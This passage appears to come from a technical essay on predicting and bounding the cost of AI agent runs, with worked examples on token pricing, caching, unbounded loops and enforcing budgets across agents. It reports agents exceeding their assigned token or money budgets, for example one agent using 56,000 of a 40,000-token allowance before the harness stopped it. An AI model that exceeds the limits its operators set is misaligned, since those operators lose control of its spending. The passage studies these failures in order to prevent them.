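A more dangerous error made the server underestimate the cost of some operations. Some Kubernetes policies can check whether a user has permission to do something, and the developers had assigned each check a cost of 350,000 units. An issue opened by cici37 (2024), in *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, reports that the cost table was not connected for these policies, so the server counted only 1 unit per check. The overall run-time cost limit should have allowed at most 28 checks, but a policy with 29 passed. The existing tests had missed the problem because they connected the cost table themselves. By then the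 feature was in general use, and the developers worried that correcting the cost would break existing policies.

### GraphQL servers count before they fetch

GraphQL is a language for querying servers. A single query can request nested data, such as a user's repositories, the issues in each repository and the comments on each issue. Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the answer, so a query of a few lines can request millions of items.

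GitHub, which hosts software projects, bounds the number of items a query could return before running it. *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* requires every request for a list to specify a size from 1 to 100, and allows at most 500,000 items in total. GitHub rejects a query for 100 repositories, 100 issues in each and 100 comments on each issue, because it could return 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,100 items. Requesting only 40 comments per issue lowers the maximum to 410,100, which is within the limit. Because the client supplies all the sizes, the server can compute the maximum without any information about the actual data.

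The count treats all items equally, although some take much more work to fetch. GitHub therefore also limits GraphQL queries, as they run, to 60 seconds of processor time per minute.

According to *A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis* (2020), static analyses of this kind assume the worst possible data. This assumption keeps them fast and makes the result an upper bound. An alternative is to query the database for the real sizes first, which gives a closer figure but works only if those queries take little computation.

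A query's actual cost can be far below its worst case. If most repositories have three issues, a query that requests up to 100 from each will return a small fraction of its maximum. In *Learning GraphQL Query Costs*, Mavroudeas, Baudart and colleagues (2021) found that static analysis tends to grossly overestimate costs. They trained a model on past queries and responses, and its predictions were much more accurate on data from commercial services. A server could use such estimates to schedule or price ordinary queries, but it would still need the static count to refuse a query that might return a million items.

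## What makes the cost of an agent run hard to predict?

A static count shows that the fact-checking plan makes at most 3,050 model calls, but converting that count to money requires a price per call. The one cent used so far was a convenient assumption, and so is the fixed maximum per call in the cost bound for $\lambda_A$. Providers charge for the amount of text a model reads and writes, and much of that text doesn't exist until the run is under way. In many agents, the model's replies also determine the number of calls.

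### What an agent run pays for

Input tokens are the ones a model reads, and output tokens are the ones it writes, including any reasoning before the answer. Output usually costs several times more per token. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of one of the strongest public models, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At these prices, a call that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 costs 1.2 cents, and one that reads 10,000 and writes 1,000 costs 12 cents. A run of 3,050 calls would cost $36.60 at the smaller size and $366 at the larger.

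Some tool calls have their own price, such as web searches, which Anthropic charges for on top of tokens. Whatever a tool returns also becomes input for the next model call, which adds to the token charge. Even a tool the agent never uses adds input tokens, because its description is part of the model's input. For Claude 4 models, the text editor tool adds 700 input tokens.

Waiting for a tool uses no tokens, but it delays the result and lengthens the rental of any machine the agent has hired by the hour.

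### Why twice the turns can cost nearly four times as much

In a typical agent, each turn is a model call followed by a tool call. The model stores nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation, called the context, each time.

Suppose the context starts at 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000. The first turn reads 5,000 tokens, the second 7,000, and the twentieth 43,000. Over n turns, the total is

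5,000n + 2,000(0 + 1 + ... + (n − 1)) = 1,000n² + 4,000n.

Twenty turns therefore read 480,000 input tokens and forty turns read 1,760,000, or 3.7 times as many.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect with a rule for joining two stretches of a run. If the first stretch adds g tokens to the context and the second contains n calls, the model reads n × g more tokens in the second stretch than it would if that stretch ran on its own. In the example, the first twenty turns add 40,000 tokens to the context, so the model reads 480,000 + 20 × 40,000 = 1,280,000 tokens in the next twenty, for a total of 1,760,000 over all forty turns.

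The rule also means that long text costs more the earlier it arrives. In a 40-turn run, the model reads a 10,000-token file 38 times if the agent opens it on turn 2, but only once if the agent opens it on turn 39. A limit on turns therefore bounds the number of input tokens only if something also limits how much each turn can add.

### What prompt caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider keeps the results of processing a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts with the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of caching mistakes in agents, explains that the discount requires an exact match from the beginning.

 

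Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. Reading it back usually costs 10% of the input price, but on Claude Fable 5.2 it costs 2.5%, or $0.20 per million tokens.

Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 tokens added on each turn are the model's output and the rest come from tools. With the five-minute cache, the example costs:

| | 20 turns | 40 turns |
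|---|---|---|
| No caching | $4.24 | $14.88 |
| Cache works on every turn | $0.92 | $1.97 |
| Cache expires before every turn | $5.20 | $18.40 |

When the cache works, forty turns cost only about twice as much as twenty. But the cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of turns, and by 200 turns it makes up half the bill.

The last row shows the cost if every tool call takes more than five minutes, so that the run is charged for storing the whole context again each time. A harness that puts the current time at the top of every prompt has the same problem, because no prompt then starts like the one before. Caching lowers the usual cost but raises the worst-case cost, and a reviewer who needs a bound has to use the worst case unless the harness prevents it.

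*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured how much money caching saved in 500 agent sessions, using four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Costs fell by between 41% and 80%.

### The same task at different prices

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 programming tasks, running each model four times on each task. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

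On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers examined more closely, rereading cached text was the largest expense at every stage. Individual turns were expensive when they added new text, for example by opening a file or running tests.

In the most extreme case, two runs of the same task by the same model differed about 30-fold in total tokens. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs of a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though more runs would probably have shown a wider gap.

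Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off as cost increased further. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none solved than on the 230 that all solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi-K2.

A reviewer can't reliably guess the cost from how hard a task looks. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. The price per token isn't a reliable guide either, because Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

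### Asking the agent for an estimate

Agents predicted their own token use poorly in a study by Bai and colleagues. Each agent explored a task and ran the existing tests, then predicted its token use without solving the problem. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so the predictions accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. All eight models tended to underestimate their use, especially of input tokens.

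The estimates also cost money. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as the task, but those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task.

An agent learns more as it works, so later estimates could be better. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software problems and a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs, then showed each model its own run up to a given turn. The model had to give a range for the remaining cost or say that it could no longer finish within the budget.

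In successful runs, the true figure fell within the model's estimated range 0% to 50% of the time, depending on the model and task. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every kind of task. Models that solved more tasks were not reliably better at estimating. For spending in the warehouse task, projecting from the average spending so far was often as accurate as asking the model.

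Warnings of failure also came late. After using 60% of the budget in runs that went on to fail, the models still predicted more than 70% of the time that they could finish. Stopping at the first warning would still have cut the tokens used in failed runs by between 28% and 64%, depending on the model, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training improved forecasts of success more than estimates of cost. A small model trained on the box-pushing puzzles went from 26% to about 90% accuracy in judging whether it could finish, but its estimated ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time.

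### Forecasting from past runs

Ouyang and colleagues forecast costs without asking the agent for an estimate. They collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models and trained a statistical model to predict token use from the task description and the run so far. It updates the forecast after every call. The updates take about 33 milliseconds in total for an average programming run.

For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the average errors were:

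| Forecast | Average error in tokens | Error when always guessing the past median |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run, before it starts | 144,000 | 179,000 |
| Rest of the run, after each call | 80,000 | 130,000 |
| One call, just before the model replies | 65 | 74 |

The median run used 245,000 tokens in one harness and 315,000 in the other, so an error of 144,000 is about half of a typical run. A single call is much easier to predict because the harness already has the input and only the length of the reply is unknown. Most of the uncertainty is about which calls will follow.

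The researchers compared their method with four others, including asking the agent. Before the run, its error was on average 2.2% larger than that of the best alternative in each case, across all models and kinds of task. Once the run was under way, its error was 27.8% smaller. The method therefore adds little when a reviewer has to approve a plan, but it is useful for monitoring a run.

The forecaster also needs data from similar past tasks. On unfamiliar kinds of task, its forecasts during a run had errors 47% larger than those in the agents' own estimates. After training on 20 tasks of the new kind, its errors were 15% smaller.

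### Do agents choose cheap plans?

An agent that can't predict its costs might still keep them low by choosing cheaper tools. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on travel planning. Each step had a tool with a random price, and some tools combined several steps for slightly more or less than the separate tools cost together. The agent could see all the prices and had to find the cheapest sequence.

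GPT-5, the best model in the test, found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks. When prices changed during the run without an announcement, that rate fell to 34.9% in the hardest setting. The test counts any other sequence as a failure, even one that costs only slightly more, so these figures don't show how much money the agents wasted. Most models usually completed the task, whether or not they found the cheapest sequence.

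Telling an agent how much money it has left does not reliably keep it within budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which strong models received this information after every tool call and still often overspent, mainly through repeated retries and fruitless searches. More advanced reasoning models kept to the budget better, but were so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed.

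The budget may also leave out much of the cost. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), one training prompt includes the agent's remaining token budget, which counts only the tokens the agent writes. An agent could stay within such a budget while filling its context with long tool results, even though input usually makes up most of the bill.

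### Why a forecast is not a bound

Retries are the clearest example of how the cost of a run can be hard to predict even when its average is known. Suppose a search costs 5 cents and returns something useful one time in four, independently of earlier attempts. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds needs four attempts on average, so the expected cost is 20 cents. But about 6% of the time it needs more than ten attempts, and about once in 315 times it needs more than twenty, which cost over a dollar. No fixed budget is certain to be enough.

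Capping the agent at three attempts limits the cost of a run to 15 cents. This limit is lower than the forecast because the agent now gives up 42% of the time.

A forecast can include a range, but some runs will fall outside it. Ouyang and colleagues designed their pre-run ranges to contain 90% of outcomes, but the ranges contained 82%. Such ranges are also reliable only if future runs resemble past ones, and they may not if the provider changes the model or the agent gets a new tool. Hostile text in a tool's output can also make an agent use far more tokens than usual.

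Forecasts are useful for comparing models, scheduling work, and deciding which runs need a person's attention. They can also help set a total budget for many runs, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. This doesn't work for the agents' own estimates, because most of them err in the same direction.

The upper bound on a run's cost may be far above the usual cost. Ouyang and colleagues capped each run at 30 million tokens, roughly 100 times what the median GPT-5.4 run used on SWE-bench Verified. Someone deciding whether to risk the money needs to know the cap, but planning next month's spending requires a forecast of likely costs.

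### What the plan fixes and what the run decides

A reviewer can read part of the cost from the plan and the limits it declares. The rest depends on what models and tools return:

| Part of the cost | Fixed before the run | Decided during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | Caps on loops and lists | Documents found, claims extracted, attempts needed |
| Input tokens | Written instructions, tool descriptions | Tool results and earlier replies |
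| Output tokens | Any cap on length | How much the model writes |
| Tool charges | Which tools the plan may call | How often it calls them, and with what requests |
| Waiting | Any time limits | How quickly each service replies |

The fact-checking plan caps its loops in advance and limits each model call to one document, or one claim with its evidence. The context therefore doesn't grow from call to call, and the total input is at most the number of calls times the largest input.

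Another plan might be a single line that asks an agent to check the facts and report back. The reviewer can see the question and that there is only one call, but everything that follows depends on the agent's replies. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) separates the visible cost of such a call, for the question and the answer, from the hidden cost of the work in between. Two calls with equally long questions and answers can have very different hidden costs, because one may need a quick lookup and the other a long series of searches and repairs. The caller generally can't estimate the hidden cost from the question and answer, and even the bill may show only a total.

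The plan's author can make more of the cost predictable by replacing the open-ended request with written steps and capped loops. The agent is then less free to respond to something the author did not foresee, such as a document that turns out to be a scanned image and needs a different tool.

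## How can an agent plan carry a cost limit that holds?

A plan's cost limit holds only if it covers everything in the plan that can repeat and the harness enforces it during the run. Some agent programs have no limit to enforce. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification in late 2025. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and it cost $47,000.

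### Loops without a limit

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built IAL-Scan, a tool that searches agent programs for loops that could keep making model or tool calls forever. They ran it on 6,549 Python applications from GitHub that use common agent frameworks, the libraries that supply an agent's main loop. IAL-Scan flagged 340 loops, and a language model discarded those that looked harmless, leaving 74. The researchers confirmed by hand that 68 of these, in 47 projects, were unbounded.

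Fewer than one project in a hundred was affected, but this figure is a minimum because the researchers later found seven loops that the tool had missed. When they repeated the filtering step with the same language model, it kept only 64 of the 68 loops the second time and 60 the third.

| What repeats | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
| Tool calls, for as long as the model requests them | 16 |
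| Conversation between agents | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
| Delegation to another agent, or evaluation by one | 5 |

Many of these loops have an exit condition, but it depends on the model's output. For example, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA calls a model inside an endless loop and leaves the loop once the model returns text or requests a tool. If the reply is empty, the program adds an instruction to give a real answer and tries again. The loop continues for as long as the replies are empty, and each retry uses slightly more input tokens because the prompt has grown.

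Other programs have a limit in the wrong place. Suppose one agent may take ten turns to write an answer, and a second agent evaluates the answer and can send it back. The ten-turn limit applies to each answer separately, so the run can continue forever if nothing limits the number of evaluations. IAL-Scan therefore maps which steps can follow which, including those that a framework triggers implicitly, and finds the cycles. For each cycle that includes a costly call, it checks whether a limit applies to the cycle itself.

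A reviewer can also miss a limit that exists. All six of the tool's false alarms were loops with a working limit set somewhere else, such as a framework's default of three iterations or a counter outside the loop. A plan is easier to review if it states every limit in one place.

A general-purpose language model was less effective at finding such loops. A coding agent based on GPT-5.5, given three minutes per project, found 50 of the 68 loops in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had flagged something. The same model found 23 when it read files one at a time. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 loops are the ones it found. Newer models may do better.

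### Which limits agent software offers

Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks in early 2026. All eight could limit the number of iterations and the running time. Seven fully supported token limits, and the eighth, LangGraph, partly supported them. None supported a monetary budget.

The limit on iterations has a different name in almost every framework. Hou and colleagues list `max_turns` in the OpenAI Agents SDK, `max_iter` in CrewAI, `max_iterations` in LangChain and a recursion limit in LangGraph. Developers can set these limits too high, switch them off or apply them to the wrong loop.

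Bhardwaj and colleagues found similar gaps in newer software when they examined two harnesses in August 2026. Microsoft's harness could cap the iterations in a single request, but the team found no documented limit on tokens or elapsed time. DeepSeek's harness could cap the number of rounds, but its developers had postponed limits on tokens, price and time. Both products were changing quickly, so a reviewer should check the version in use.

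Even simple limits can greatly reduce token use. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with up to six rounds and no token limit. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461 with the limits. Much of the reduction probably came from avoiding a few very long runs, since use varied far more without the limits. The agents solved 37 problems with the limits and 42 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the limited runs, the agents also received updates on their remaining budget, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the limits from that of the updates.

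### When a later step can send work back

If every loop in a plan has a cap, a reviewer can bound the work by multiplying and adding. This is harder if a later step can send work back to an earlier, finished step, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call a repair. In their harness, each step has a worker, which makes up to a fixed number of attempts, and a separate check that accepts or rejects each attempt. If all of a step's attempts fail, the harness can return to an earlier step and rerun it and everything that depends on it, with their attempts restored.

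The plan also states R, the largest number of repair rounds in the whole run. If the steps have caps m₁ to mₖ, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + ... + mₖ).

In the first pass, the number of attempts is at most the sum of the step caps, and the same limit applies to each repair round. A plan with four steps, up to three attempts per step and R = 2 repair rounds therefore makes at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. If repairs rerun only the last two steps, the maximum is 12 + 6 + 6 = 24. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the looser formula because an operator can calculate it from the plan's settings without tracing which steps depend on which.

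R has to be a single number for the whole run. Suppose instead that each step has its own allowance of one repair, which the harness restores whenever it reruns the step. A plan drafts a report, then checks its length, then checks its sources:

1. The draft is too long, so the length check uses its repair and sends it back.
2. The new draft is shorter but leaves out a source, so the source check uses its repair. This reruns the length check too and restores its allowance.
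3. The next draft includes the source but is too long again. The length check sends it back, which restores the source check's allowance.

The two checks can continue like this forever without either exceeding its allowance. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the same problem as two steps that repair each other while both counters still allow more repairs. If the whole run had a single counter that was never restored, the third repair in this example would be impossible at R = 2. Separate allowances would also work if the harness never restored them, and their sum would then replace R.

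The proof of the bound uses a lexicographic order, like the one used for the Ackermann function, that compares the number of remaining repair rounds first and the number of remaining attempts second. It assumes that every attempt and check ends, and that the plan does not pause for a person's approval.

The count of repair rounds also has to survive a crash, so the harness reads it from a permanent log of the run. When the researchers kept the count in memory instead, each restart reset it to zero and their test never finished.

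A second kind of limit stops a step after several attempts in a row that change nothing. With a cap of ten attempts and a limit of three without a change, a worker that never changed anything stopped after three. This shortens a stalled run, but the worst case is still ten attempts, because a worker can make a useless change every time.

### Adding up money and time

A limit on the number of attempts also limits total cost and running time once each attempt has a maximum price and duration. Shanghooshabad combines these maximums using the same rules as for the call counts in the fact-checking plan, adding them along a sequence, taking the largest at a branch and multiplying by the iteration limit in a loop. Money and time differ only for parallel steps, whose costs add up but which take only as long as the slowest step.

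The total also has to include cancellations, failure reports and whatever the plan does when a service or a person doesn't answer in time. It has to include retries too, because a software library that silently repeats a failed call up to twice can turn every call in the plan into three.

Steps can run in parallel only if none of them changes anything that another reads or changes. Two searches of the same index are independent only if both use the same version of it, because an update between them could make their order matter.

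### The price of the fact-checking plan

With caps of 50 documents, 20 claims per document and 3 attempts per claim, the fact-checking plan makes at most 3,050 model calls. If the harness limits each call to $0.03 and 30 seconds, and searches are treated as free and instant, the plan costs at most $91.50 and takes at most 91,500 seconds (about 25.4 hours) when the calls run in sequence.

The plan can process the documents in parallel because checking one document does not require the results from another. Each document needs at most 61 calls in a row, which take 30.5 minutes. If the provider accepts 50 calls at once, the whole plan takes at most 30.5 minutes, and the maximum cost is still $91.50.

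Now suppose that an ordinary program checks the finished results, without calling a model, and can send the plan back to its first search. Each full repair adds the price of another complete run:

| Full repairs | Model calls | Cost | Time in sequence | Time with 50 documents in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,050 | $91.50 | 25.4 hours | 30.5 minutes |
| 1 | 6,100 | $183.00 | 50.8 hours | 61 minutes |
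| 2 | 9,150 | $274.50 | 76.3 hours | 91.5 minutes |

If each repair reruns only one document, at $1.83 or less, two repairs bring the total to at most $95.16. The general formula would give $274.50. A reviewer can get a much tighter limit by checking how far back each repair goes.

The calculation also shows which caps affect the total cost most. Reducing the attempts per claim from three to two removes 1,000 calls and saves $30. Raising the price limit for the 50 extraction calls to $0.20 each, so that they can read longer documents, adds only $8.50. Searches are rarely free, and at one cent each the 3,001 searches would add $30.01.

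To enforce a limit of $0.03 per call, the harness has to count the tokens in the prompt before sending it and set a maximum length for the reply. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, $0.03 pays for 2,000 input tokens and 350 output tokens. The harness must shorten a longer prompt or refuse to send it.

### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent that delegates work also has to divide its budget. Ye and Tan require budget conservation, which means all the agents together may not use more than the original total. If a parent agent has $10 left and allows each of five sub-agents to spend $10, it has authorised $50.

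One suggestion is for the parent agent to first reserve 10–15% of the budget for coordination and surprises. It can divide the rest equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the sub-agents request, up to a cap. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused share returns to the reserve. For example, if the parent has 100,000 tokens, reserves 10% and divides the rest equally among three sub-agents, each receives 30,000. If the first uses 18,000, the other 12,000 return to the reserve, which then holds 22,000 tokens for any sub-agent that runs short.

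Ye and Tan tested this with three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. They found zero violations, but this meant only that the agents' shares never added up to more than the total budget. An agent could still exceed its own limit, and in one trial an agent limited to 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness stopped it.

A harness can check the division of the budget before it makes any model call. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) does this for iterations, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs between agents. The check's running time grows only in proportion to the number of agents and connections.

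In their example, a coordinating agent has 30 iterations and 100 calls:

| Agent | Iterations | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 15 | 50 |
| Coder | 5 | 15 |
| Tester | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 30 | 100 |

The sub-agents' shares add up to the whole limit, so the coordinator has nothing left for its own work. The formal rule in the same paper adds the parent's own use to its sub-agents' shares, so even one call by the coordinator would break the rule.

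Talluri and colleagues add up the running times of agents even when they run in parallel, while Shanghooshabad uses only the longest time. Adding is safe but can greatly overestimate the running time. For the fact-checking plan with its documents processed in parallel, it would give 25.4 hours instead of 30.5 minutes, so a reviewer with a one-hour deadline would reject a plan that meets it.

The guarantee also assumes that the cost of every tool call is fixed and known. The cost of a model call varies, but a harness can enforce a maximum and use that as the fixed cost. If it used the average instead, the limit would apply only to the average cost across runs, and individual runs could exceed it.

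### Limits that nothing enforces

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a time limit in their own system did not work. Each of the 69 ready-made loops in their catalogue had a declared maximum running time. The harness displayed this limit before the run and recorded it afterwards, but compared it with the elapsed time only before each attempt. In one loop with a limit of 120 seconds, a single attempt ran for more than 300 seconds, and ended only because the program that launched the agent had a separate 300-second limit.

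Because nothing enforced the limits during an attempt, nobody had noticed that most of them were unrealistic. In 65 of the 69 loops, the author had allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. The tests passed because they used a demonstration worker that finished in 0.4 seconds. The researchers then measured 31 turns by four real coding agents. The median was 48.3 seconds and the longest 270.6, so 60 seconds was barely enough for one typical turn.

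The researchers fixed the enforcement first. The harness now calculates the remaining time before each attempt and stops waiting for the agent when that time runs out. They then set new limits that allow 90 seconds per attempt, plus some time for a final handover. Three-quarters of the measured turns had taken 72.5 seconds or less, and they rounded this up to 90. They did not allow for the slowest turn on every attempt, because the time limit would then never take effect before the cap on attempts.

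The limit on unproductive attempts had also failed. The harness detected changes by comparing the files with a copy that it made at the start of the run and never updated. After one successful change, every later attempt looked productive, so the limit could not stop the run.

Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. When they removed their own fix, a run with a two-second limit continued for 60.1 seconds. A reviewer who cannot read the harness's code can run a similar check by setting a very low limit, giving the agent a slow task and timing how long it takes to stop.

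### The call that crosses the limit

A harness can check a money limit before every call and still exceed it. Providers generally report the full token count only after a reply is complete, so a check that compares past spending with the limit leaves out the cost of the next call. Ye and Tan acknowledge that one expensive call can exceed the budget in their system, which can only block the calls that follow.

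Suppose a reviewer gives the fact-checking plan a limit of $20, which covers the more typical run of 318 calls, costing at most $9.54. If the harness only checks that spending is below $20, it allows another call at $19.99 and may end up at $20.02. With 50 documents in parallel, 50 calls can pass the check at once and bring the total to $21.49. Without a maximum price per call, the total could exceed the limit by any amount.

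The harness can avoid this by reserving the full $0.03 before each call, as in the gas-style accounting described earlier. With $1.00 left and 50 documents waiting, it starts 33 calls and holds back 17. Parallel calls must draw on one shared counter that handles one reservation at a time, or two of them could reserve the same money. The method leaves a little of the budget unused, and it works only for calls with an enforceable maximum price, which a call to another company's agent may not have.

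### Work that continues after a timeout

A remote job can keep running up charges after a local timeout, so Shanghooshabad calls either for a limit at the service doing the work or for the harness to set aside enough money to pay for the job if it finishes.

In the fact-checking plan, the harness stops waiting for a model call after 30 seconds, but the provider may still complete the reply and charge for it. If the harness returns the $0.03 to the budget and tries again, it may pay $0.06 for a call it records as $0.03. If this happened once for every call, the plan would cost up to $183 while the harness recorded $91.50.

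Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how the same mistake can lead to an extra payment:

1. A coordinator may make two payments and gives one each to workers A and B.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back its allowance.
4. B uses that allowance for another payment.
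5. A's original payment goes through, which makes three.

Each worker received one payment, so the coordinator divided the budget correctly. The error was treating the timeout as proof that A's payment had failed.

Under the rules that Zhu and Wang propose, the allowance stays in use until the payment service confirms the payment's outcome. If the payment went through, the coordinator counts the allowance as spent. If the service confirms that the payment did not go through and no longer can, the allowance becomes available again. If nobody can find out, the coordinator permanently writes off the allowance. This may waste part of the budget, but it keeps the total within the limit. It also requires a service that can identify every request and reliably report its outcome.

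Similar errors can occur when agents combine their work. Suppose two agents share a remaining allowance of ten calls and pass their results to a third. If the third adds the two figures, it will count twenty calls instead of ten. Zhu and Wang therefore track where each part of a budget came from and which agent holds it. An agent that loses contact with the others can spend only what it already holds, because it can't check whether another agent has used the rest.

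### Leaving enough for a handover

A limit that stops an agent without warning can waste all the agent's work. If the next run starts from the same point with the same budget and no record of the first, it may stop at the same place. A task that needs more than one run's budget would then never finish, no matter how many times someone runs it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the agent's original time limit for writing a summary, since adding a turn afterward would exceed the limit. With a limit of 960 seconds and a reserve of 60, the harness stops the work after 900 seconds and gives the agent up to 60 more to record what it tried and what remains. If the summary fails, the run still ends as an ordinary halt. If a person presses the stop button, the agent gets no turn to write a summary.

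The harness makes an exception to the run's time limit for the check that accepts or rejects each attempt, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. The longest possible run is therefore the declared limit plus the check's own timeout. The two are equal in the standard settings, so a run with a limit of 960 seconds can take 1,920 seconds.

The money reserved for cleanup after a halt can come out of the original limit in the same way. With Ye and Tan's 10–15%, a $20 budget would reserve $2 to $3 for cleanup, and $2 pays for 66 calls at $0.03 each. The fact-checking plan may not need this reserve, because the harness can save each verdict as it arrives and list the unsettled claims without calling a model.
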